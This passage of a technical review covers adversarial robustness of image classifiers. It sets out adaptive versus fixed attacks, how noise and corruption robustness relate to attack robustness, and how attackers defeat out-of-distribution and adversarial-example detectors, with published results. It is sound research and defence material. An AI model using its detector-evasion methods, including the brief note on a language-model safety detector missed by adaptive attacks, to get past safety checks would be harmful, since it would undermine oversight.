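Adaptive attacks take expert time, and different experts design different attacks. If one defence keeps 50% accuracy and another keeps 40%, the first may just have been tested with a weaker attack. Running a fixed set of attacks takes less time and tests every defence in the same way.

To compare defences, Carlini and colleagues count an image as correct only if every attack on it fails. The comparison still depends on how hard people have tried to break each defence, but designers no longer gain by choosing a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues would keep fixed attacks as a basic check, move the results of those attacks to an appendix, and judge each defence by attacks designed for it.

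Much of the work of re-testing a defence comes from poor access to it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as testing them. Designers can remove most of the rebuilding by publishing their code and trained models. This matters because re-testing is rare, with about one paper that re-tests old defences for every ten that propose new ones, as Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019. Automation should make re-testing cheaper, since the agents in AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

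Talluri's software tries to standardise the process by checking for masked gradients before it runs attacks that need a lot of computation. It also calculates a quick robustness score, which ranks networks in much the same order as AutoAttack (a rank correlation of at least 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, AutoAttack is also a fixed test, so this agreement is weak evidence of how a network would fare against an attack designed for it.

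## Does robustness to noise or shifted data protect against an attacker?

Tests with noise or new photographs take much less work than designing an attack, but a good result on them usually isn't evidence of resistance to attackers. Networks that stay accurate in noise or on data from a new source often fail completely under attack, and training against attacks can make a network less accurate on foggy images.

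### One problem or two?

Ford and colleagues argue that errors on noisy inputs and errors under attack are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". Both belong to the same set of misclassified inputs, and where the boundary of that set is flat, the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error. The two kinds of robustness should therefore improve together, and Ford and colleagues recommend that designers of defences also report accuracy on corrupted images.

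Other researchers find that, in practice, a network can be robust to noise or shifted data without being robust to an attacker. One reason is that it can rely on patterns that an attacker easily changes but that ordinary damage to the image leaves intact. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that in medical images, a pattern that is extremely sensitive to tiny attacks isn't necessarily sensitive to blur, compression or a change in contrast.

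Part of the question has a mathematical answer. Let $c(x+\delta)$ be 1 if the classifier labels the altered image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the noise distribution $Q$ produces only changes that the attacker may also make, then

$$\min_{\delta\in S}c(x+\delta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[c(x+\delta)\big]$$

because a minimum is never above an average. True robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore can't exceed accuracy in noise of up to 8/255 per pixel, so resistance to the attacker guarantees resistance to that noise. The reverse doesn't follow, as the ordinary ResNet-18 with 92.6% accuracy in noise and 0% under attack showed. Fog and strong changes in contrast move many pixels by far more than 8 steps, so for them the inequality gives no guarantee in either direction.

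### What a corruption score averages

The corruption benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich applies each of its 15 corruptions to every test image at all five severities, which produces 75 altered copies of the test set. The version for ImageNet is called ImageNet-C and the one for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-10-C. The simplest score is the average accuracy over all the copies:

$$\frac{1}{75}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{accuracy}(k,s)$$

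where $k$ is the kind of corruption and $s$ its severity. For ImageNet-C, many papers instead report the mean corruption error. It divides the network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and then averages the 15 results. A score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, and lower scores are better. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) uses the same 15 corruptions and five severities for programs that outline or locate objects in a picture.

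Both scores average over images, kinds of damage, severities and random draws, and neither involves a search for the worst case. If accuracy on one of the 75 copies fell from 90% to zero, average accuracy would fall by only 1.2 percentage points, but an attacker who could choose the corruption would always use that one.

Corruption scores can also depend on incidental details such as image compression. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and tested it on the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% accurate on the published test images, which have the same kind of noise but were saved as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference. In one example, the network classified a noisy picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but classified it as a submarine after compression.

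### Training on noise and training on attacks

Ford and colleagues compared several CIFAR-10 networks on the corruption benchmark to test whether the two kinds of robustness improve together. One had ordinary training, and another was the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published. Ford's group trained others on images with added Gaussian noise. The table includes the network trained on mild noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

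| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on mild noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Adversarial training and training on noise each raised the average by nearly 5 points, which supports the idea of a single phenomenon. Adversarial training helped a great deal with noise, although it included no random noise. Training on noise also improved accuracy under attack, though less than adversarial training did.

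But both methods greatly reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast. Adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast change by 30 points, which is easy to miss because it lowers the overall average by only 0.4 points. Training with stronger noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, did even more harm and reduced the average to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

Ford and colleagues leave the cause open. A likely explanation is that both kinds of training teach the network to ignore small differences in brightness, since an attacker or the noise could have produced them. Lowering the contrast shrinks every difference, so at a tenth of the original contrast, two neighboring areas that were 80 brightness steps apart are only 8 apart. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could erase the edge between them, so a network trained to resist that attacker has learned not to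 rely on it.

The gain in the average doesn't always appear on other data. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C and on a similar benchmark for MNIST. Training against universal attacks, which use one change for many images, raised ImageNet-C accuracy only slightly, to 22.2%. The paper notes that these results disagree with those of Ford and colleagues and with Hendrycks and Dietterich's earlier result for adversarial logit pairing. Part of the difference may come from accuracy on clean images, since adversarial training often lowers it more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and a network that makes more mistakes on clean images will usually make more on foggy ones.

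### How much robustness to noise would be enough?

The best experimental support for Ford and colleagues comes from an artificial task. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks to decide whether a curve in a 60-by-60-pixel picture crosses itself. A program drew and labelled the curves, which gave the researchers 66 million training pictures without labelling errors.

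Their main network was robust to shifted data but had hardly any robustness to attack. It was 98.75% accurate, and 98.72% accurate on curves drawn with a different formula. An attack of length 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%.

Then they trained a network on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08. Its accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%, although its training data included no attacked pictures. Most of the remaining errors were on curves that people also found difficult. Even against this network, PGD was still much more effective than random noise of the same length.

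Training on noise worked much better on these curves than it had for Ford and colleagues on photographs. Kindermans and Staats suggest this is because photographs have more dimensions, which makes the surrounding space harder to cover with noisy examples, and because photograph collections have fewer pictures and less reliable labels. When they doubled the width and height of the curve pictures, and the length of the attack to match, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52%.

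The size of the attack also matters. Under the distance formula for a flat boundary, a network can keep the nearest error more than 0.15 away if its error rate in noise of standard deviation 0.08 is below about 3%, which is achievable. A change at 8/255 in a CIFAR-10 picture can be 1.74 units long. The error rate in noise of standard deviation 0.25 would have to be below two in a trillion to keep the nearest error farther away than that. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on this noise was wrong on 38% of noisy test pictures.

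Errors on noisy images imply that there are also errors close to the original image, as Ford and colleagues argue. But ruling out an attack at 8/255 would require far higher accuracy in noise than any of these networks reached. Raising that accuracy from 60% to 90% helps someone with a noisy camera, but an attacker may still be able to find an error near almost every picture.

### Why MNIST is an exception

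The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 89% accuracy under attack with a budget of 0.3, but Ford and colleagues found it less accurate than an ordinary network in most kinds of noise:

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, which overwrites scattered pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
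| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network appears to round pixels to black or white, which can explain its drop in accuracy under noise. Suppose it rounds at half brightness, or 0.5. An attacker who can change a black pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push it past that threshold, so rounding removes the whole attack. Gaussian noise has no such limit. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it pushes a black pixel past 0.5 about 5% of the time, and rounding then makes the pixel fully white. About 37 of a digit's 784 pixels would flip this way.

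The rounding protects against every change the attacker was allowed to make, but it makes some larger changes more harmful. This is consistent with the inequality above because the noise often exceeds the attacker's limit. It is an exception, though, to the link between robustness to noise and robustness to attack that Ford and colleagues found elsewhere. They treat MNIST as a special case, and the same rounding does not work on photographs, whose pixels take every brightness between black and white.

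### Noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues also propose measuring accuracy in noise as a quick check on new defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, including rounding, JPEG compression, random resizing, and a method that removes suspected noise before classification. None of them improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. This test would have warned the designers that their defences hid errors from the attack instead of removing them.

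The check works because random noise is generated without using the gradient, so masking the gradient doesn't affect it. If a defence moves a roughly flat boundary away from the images, fewer noisy copies will cross it and accuracy in noise will rise. If accuracy in noise stays the same, the boundary probably hasn't moved. A tester can run the check with some noise and the ordinary test set, without knowing how to design attacks.

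Passing the check is weak evidence of robustness to attack. A designer can pass by training on noise or adding a denoiser, and neither necessarily moves the decision boundary far enough to resist an attack of size 8/255. Failing is stronger evidence of a fault but not proof, because the MNIST network fails badly and still resists attacks within its perturbation budget. It makes sense to use the check to decide which defences need a closer look before anybody spends time on an adaptive attack.

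### Random snow and chosen snow

Comparisons between noise and attacks usually change both the kind of alteration and how it is chosen. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) separate the two in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which they have since revised. They built versions of snow, warping, compression damage and other distortions with adjustable settings. For snow, the settings are the brightness of each flake. A program can draw the settings at random, or an attacker can use PGD to find ones that fool the network.

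The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Its clean accuracy on them was 75.2%.

| Distortion | Settings drawn at random | Settings chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8% | 3.1% |
| Blocky, low-quality picture | 74.1% | 4.8% |
| Compression damage | 74.3% | 0% |
| Warping | 62.8% | 22.2% |
| Wood-grain pattern | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| Coloured polygons | 6.3% | 4.3% |

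Random snow lowered the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while snow chosen by an attacker lowered it by 72 points, although both look like snow. In a separate study with 200 classes, people identified 90.0% of the pictures with attacker-chosen snow, compared with 95.4% of clean pictures. With coloured polygons, however, an attacker gains almost nothing, because randomly coloured shapes already hide enough of the picture to fool the network.

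Snow that an attacker had prepared on a different network left the ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 29% to 38%, depending on the other network. An attacker who knows nothing about this particular network can thus do far more harm than ordinary snow, though less than an attacker who knows the network.

Random search was also much weaker than the gradient-based attack. In another comparison, Kaufmann and colleagues gave a random search 1,000 tries per picture. Average accuracy over the distortions was 74.1% under this search and 7.2% under the gradient-based attack.

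They then tested whether training that helps with random distortions also helps with ones chosen by an attacker. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup all vary the training pictures without using attacks. One of the two adversarially trained networks was trained against attacks limited to a straight-line (L2) distance of 5, and the other against attacks limited to a change of 8/255 per pixel. The first two columns of results are averages over eight distortions.

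| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, chosen | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% | 65.7 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% | 61.1 |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 4.8% | 69.2 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 43.2% | 13.9% | 89.0 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 40.6% | 10.0% | 85.1 |

The ranking of the networks nearly reverses when an attacker chooses the distortions. The adversarially trained networks do worst on random distortions and on ImageNet-C, but best against chosen distortions. DeepAugment has the best ImageNet-C score, but gains only 1.4 points over ordinary training when an attacker picks the settings. Anyone who used the corruption score to select a network to withstand attackers would therefore choose one of the weaker candidates.

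Much of the adversarially trained networks' poor performance on random distortions comes from their low accuracy on clean pictures. The 8/255 network classifies 54.5% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training barely changed the share of clean accuracy that the network keeps under random distortions, which is 74% for the 8/255 network and 73% for the ordinary one.

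### Newly collected photographs

The same problem of clean accuracy arises with photographs from a new source. A network that is better on the old test set is usually better on the new one too, so a higher score there doesn't show that a particular training method made it more robust. Taori and colleagues separate the two effects. They fitted a curve to 78 ordinary ImageNet networks that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test. A network's effective robustness is how far it lies above this curve:

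$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the predicted accuracy. For example, if networks with 76% accuracy on the standard test usually get 63% on the new photographs, one that gets 65% has an effective robustness of 2 points. They also calculate relative robustness, which is simply the change in accuracy on the new photographs when a designer applies a method to a network. A method can have positive effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both tests.

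They tested 204 networks, 86 of which were trained or designed to be robust. On ImageNetV2, new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, the curve fitted the ordinary networks almost perfectly. Most robustness methods, including adversarial training, didn't lift networks clearly above it. Among the more accurate networks, the main exceptions had been trained on much more data, and their largest reported gain was only 2.1 points. Robustness to noise, simulated weather or attack was at most a weak guide to robustness on real photographs.

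Adversarial training did help in one natural test, which uses groups of neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to people and counts a network as correct only if it labels every frame in the group correctly. Adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the curve on one video collection and 4.9 points above it on another. This makes sense, because a network's score depends on the worst of several small variations, much as it does under attack. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had negative relative robustness, at −8.5 and −0.7 points. They lost less accuracy between a typical frame and the worst one than a normally trained ResNet-50 did, but their accuracy on typical frames was so much lower that they still made more errors on the worst frames.

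Another test in the study, ImageNet-A, consists of real photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified. Its creators chose the photographs once, using only that network, so for any other network ImageNet-A is closer to a fixed attack. Networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 do little better than guessing on the photographs, while more accurate networks do much better. A good score is no evidence of how a network would do on photographs that somebody picks to fool it.

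*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 training methods using more than 100,000 models. A model that improved on one kind of shift tended to improve on others, and simple random alterations of the training images worked best overall. Nobody chose these shifts to defeat the model, so the result gives no reason to expect the same improvement against an attacker.

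Training against attacks can also make a model less robust to shifts that break a spurious correlation, such as a background that goes with a label in the training pictures but not elsewhere. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) starts from this earlier finding and identifies exceptions at smaller attack budgets, so the harm depends partly on the strength of the attacks used in training.

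### All three measured on the same networks

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured all three kinds of robustness on 326 ImageNet networks, using two gradient attacks, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and five sets of unusual pictures such as sketches, artworks and silhouettes. To remove the effect of clean accuracy, they divided each result by it, so a score of 60% means that a network kept 60% of its clean accuracy.

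Hesse and colleagues found no statistically significant rank correlation between robustness to attack and robustness to either corruption or the unusual pictures. A network's rank on either of those tests is therefore of little help in predicting its rank under attack. They point out that earlier studies, some of which had found positive correlations, used fewer and older networks.

The three kinds of robustness can affect each other even when the correlation across many networks is near zero. Some changes in training move them in the same direction and others in opposite directions, and these effects can cancel out over a large collection. The table shows the average share of clean accuracy that networks kept before and after several such changes.

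| Change from standard training | Under attack | With corruptions | On unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 12% → 52% | 66% → 62% | 60% → 63% |
| Larger training set, for transformers | 21% → 17% | 69% → 75% | 61% → 69% |
| Training on pictures with text | 18% → 10% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% |
| A1, a long training recipe | 12% → 47% | 50% → 6% | 52% → 31% |
| Learning from unlabelled pictures first | 16% → 24% | 67% → 73% | 58% → 73% |

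Adversarial training had a large effect under attack, but its small effects on the other two tests weren't statistically significant. Networks trained on pictures with text were on average as accurate on sketches and silhouettes as on ordinary photographs, but lost 90% of their accuracy under attack. Testing only on unusual pictures would have made them look like the most robust networks in the study.

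The A1 result calls for some caution because masked gradients can produce a rise like this one, from 12% to 47% without any attacked pictures in training. Both attacks in the study, PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method, rely on gradients. Hesse and colleagues compared their measure with AutoAttack and reached very similar conclusions overall, but that doesn't rule out masked gradients in one group of networks.

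Networks first trained on unlabelled pictures improved on average in all three tests, so a designer doesn't always have to trade one kind of robustness for another. But even these networks lost about three quarters of their clean accuracy under attack, compared with about a quarter on corrupted or unusual pictures.

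## Can a detector of unfamiliar inputs stop an attacker?

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input is similar enough to the training data for the classifier to label it. If it isn't, the system can withhold a label or pass the input to a person. These detectors often work well on ordinary unfamiliar pictures, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 gets past most of them. Training a detector against attacks helps, but its accuracy still falls a lot under attack.

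### A score and a threshold

The detector scores how familiar each input looks and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposes a simple score, the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. If the classifier is 98% sure that a picture shows a cat, the score is 0.98. Networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar pictures than about pictures they classify correctly.

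A detector can accept an unfamiliar input or reject a familiar one. The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it rejects. Suppose a system receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are unfamiliar:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 familiar pictures | 9,405 | 495 |
| 100 unfamiliar pictures | 10 | 90 |

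The detector rejects 90% of unfamiliar pictures and wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones. Because unfamiliar pictures are rare, 495 of the 585 rejections are false alarms. A lower threshold would reduce false alarms but let in more unfamiliar pictures.

Researchers often compare detectors at a false alarm rate of 5%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports that, at that rate, a method called ODIN raised the detection rate from 65.3% to 95.7% on images that nobody had altered to fool the detector.

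Another common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar pictures score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.70 and 0.40. The familiar picture scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. If an attacker raises both unfamiliar scores above 0.95, the AUROC falls to 0%.

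A detector should not reject every unusual picture. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no class for sunflowers, so any label it gives a picture of one is wrong. But it does have a class for cats, so it should try to label a blurred picture of a cat, even though the blur may lower its confidence as much as a sunflower would.

It is less clear whether a detector should reject a familiar picture that an attacker has altered. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for rejecting such pictures unnecessarily. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) say that it depends on the alteration. They would still count a picture with something like camera noise as familiar, but a highly unusual alteration arguably makes it unfamiliar. Rejecting an altered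 picture prevents a wrong label, but it also lets an attacker make the system refuse legitimate pictures.

### Three ways to attack a detector

Let $q(x)$ be the familiarity score and $\tau$ the threshold, so that the detector accepts $x$ if $q(x)\ge\tau$. An attacker who wants an unfamiliar picture to pass looks for the change that raises its score most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} q(x+\delta)$$

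The attacker minimises the same quantity to get a familiar picture rejected. This could be worthwhile for the attacker if every rejection stops a machine or takes up an operator's time.

The attacker may also want the classifier to give a familiar picture a wrong label without the detector noticing. This is a search for a change within the budget that meets two conditions:

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad q(x+\delta)\ge\tau$$

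PGD can search for a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector by raising a weighted sum, $L(f(x+\delta),y)+\lambda\,q(x+\delta)$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the search may end at a picture that fools the classifier but not the detector. If $\lambda$ is too large, the picture may pass the detector but still be classified correctly. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. When attacked this way with three different weights, the detector on its own had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% at a 5% false alarm rate.

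### Ten detectors of attacked images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors designed to recognise attacked images rather than unfamiliar ones in general. The attackers either didn't know there was a detector, knew its type but not its parameters, or knew everything about it. All the attacks were targeted.

Several detectors did badly even against an attacker who was unaware of them. One detector, a small network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%.

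To attack a classifier and a separate detector network together, they combined the two into one classifier with an extra class, "attacked". Let $z_{\max}$ be the classifier's highest class score and $d$ the detector's output, which is positive if it considers the image attacked. The extra class gets the score

$$(1+d)\,z_{\max}$$

Suppose an altered image of a cat gets its highest score, 10, for "dog". If $d$ is 0.3, the extra class scores 13 and wins. If the attacker keeps changing the image until $d$ is −0.2, the extra class scores 8, so "dog" wins and the image passes the detector. An ordinary attack aimed at "dog" on the combined classifier therefore satisfies both conditions.

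With full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors. They measured how far an image had to move, in straight-line distance, with and without the detector:

| Detector | Data | Distance without it | Distance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
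| Disagreement between randomised runs | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The two largest changes to MNIST digits were just becoming noticeable to people, but all the changes to CIFAR-10 images remained invisible.

The detector based on randomised runs resisted attack best. It switches off random parts of the network, classifies the image 30 times and measures how much the answers differ. It caught 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack, which used the extra-class method. Carlini and Wagner then looked for changes that fooled many randomised versions of the network at once, and 98% of those attacks succeeded. Testing only the first attack would have made the detector seem much stronger than it was.

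Another detector relied on faint marks near the edges of attacked MNIST digits, where ordinary digits are almost always black. An attacker can avoid changing those pixels, and CIFAR-10 images have no such border. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had found a property that always separates attacked images from natural ones. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, because a high detection rate is of little use if the detector also rejects many ordinary images.

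### Confidence far from the training data

A detector that relies on the classifier's confidence can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because networks can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common type that replaces negative numbers with zero between layers.

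ReLU networks are piecewise linear, with a finite number of regions. Multiply an input by a growing number $\alpha$, and it moves away from the origin in a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$. With two classes and scores of $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the network's confidence in the first class is

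$$\frac{e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+e^{\alpha}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}}$$

This is 73% at $\alpha=1$, 99.3% at $\alpha=5$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=10$. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical weights in a region.

Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so real images can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested images within the permitted range. They scaled up images of random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values back to the range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the clipped images.

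They also compared three ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the network's average confidence on smoothed noise images under each method, before and after an attacker altered the images to raise that confidence. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

| Training | Noise | Attacked noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 100% |
| With noise images added | 10.0% | 98.5% |
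| With attacked noise images added (ACET) | 10.0% | 11.2% |

Training on plain noise solved the problem only for plain noise. ACET's protection is much weaker for real photographs, although its result against an attacker with a budget of 0.3, almost ten times 8/255, looks impressive. Meinke and colleagues trained an ACET network with photographs as the unfamiliar images and attacked it with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers fell from 99.3% to 4.6%.

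### Attacks within 8/255

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) reports PGD attacks at 8/255 directly on the scores of many detectors. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from eight other collections, including handwritten digits, flowers and birds. The table gives the AUROC for some of the detectors.

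| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, distance from the known classes | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, highest probability | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| OSAD, highest probability | 69.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 15.4% |
| ALOE, highest probability | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
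| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The detector that was most accurate without an attack fell to an AUROC of 0% when both kinds of image were attacked, meaning that it rated every unfamiliar image as more familiar than every familiar one. This test, shown in the last column, is very severe because moving both scores in effect doubles the attacker's budget. Someone trying to get one unfamiliar image accepted usually can't alter other people's familiar images, so the column for attacks on unfamiliar images alone is closer to that threat.

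The last three detectors in the table were all meant to resist attacks. OSAD's designers had attacked only its classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the classifier in one version of OSAD, its AUROC was 81.3%, but it fell to 54.4% when they attacked the detector.

A detector can also be robust to attacks in only one direction. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tested PRO, which uses the lowest score it can reach by making a small change to the input. Under attacks of size 8/255, one version had an AUROC of 56.0% when the attacker lowered the scores of familiar images, but only 10.5% when the attacker raised the scores of unfamiliar ones.

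Their own detector, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of each input. It takes the median score and adds a bonus if the scores are high and vary little. This makes it about equally robust in both directions. More noise helps against attacks but makes the detector worse at its ordinary job:

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, unfamiliar images attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
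| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

With the best underlying score, ROSS reached 58.8% under this attack, compared with 17.9% for that score alone. The gain is large, but 58.8% is still not far above guessing. At a 5% false alarm rate, ROSS accepted 82% of the attacked unfamiliar images. The true figure may be worse, because the main attack targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS as a whole. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the whole detector and found that attack weaker, but they ran it at 4/255 and with only five noisy copies.

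Detectors for related tasks show the same pattern. Some learn a single class and flag everything else. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that seven ordinary detectors of this type had AUROCs between 0.7% and 16.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) presents a stronger method for finding defects in photographs of products. With perturbations of up to 8/255, its AUROC on one dataset fell from 97.7% to 76.2% under PGD and to 67.1% under an attack adapted to the whole detector.

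A detector with a good AUROC under attack could still fail to stop an attacker, because a deployed system uses one threshold and the attacker only has to get past that. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) makes this point about its own detector, which ranked ordinary unsafe inputs well but flagged none of the adaptive attacks.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

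A detector can reject an attacked image without working out what it shows, whereas a classifier has to label it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, if computing time is unlimited, this advantage at most doubles the size of the perturbation a defence can withstand.

He counts a system with a detector as robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\varepsilon$. From any such system, he builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at $\varepsilon/2$. Given an image $\hat{x}$, the new classifier works as follows:

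1. Run the original system on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker has moved an image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The search will find an input that the original system accepts, because $x$ itself is accepted and is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. That input is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from $x$. The original system gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the input's label is correct.

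Suppose a detector is robust at 8/255, and an attacker with a budget of 4/255 raises a pixel's brightness from 120 to 124. The search then covers the values from 120 to 128, which include the original and are all within 8 steps of it. The detector therefore yields a classifier robust at 4/255.

The classifier is far too slow to use. With nine possible values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, there can be about $10^{2931}$ images to search, and no known method reliably finds one that the detector accepts quickly. The construction also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. This detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within $\varepsilon/2$. But it also rejects some unaltered images, so its clean accuracy can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

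Tramèr uses the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, there must be a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data reached about 79% at the time. The claim about the detector therefore deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to have beaten the classifier record by 11 points.

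Many papers report only detection and false alarm rates, which Tramèr converts into a minimum robust accuracy by subtracting every kind of error from 100%. One detector had a clean error rate of 5%, missed up to 19% of attacks and raised false alarms on up to 20% of clean images, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at half the distance. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any known one, though none of the papers reported such an advance. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of them.

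A detector can pass this check without being robust. Failing the check doesn't prove there is an error, because unlimited computing time might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts this, since robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation. Results with mathematical guarantees also fit his theorem closely. The best proven accuracy he cites is 39% for a CIFAR-10 classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

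### The case for detectors

Tramèr's theorem applies to altered versions of familiar images. It does not limit how well a detector can reject altered images of unfamiliar objects, such as sunflowers, so a detector might reject them even if the classifier is easy to fool.

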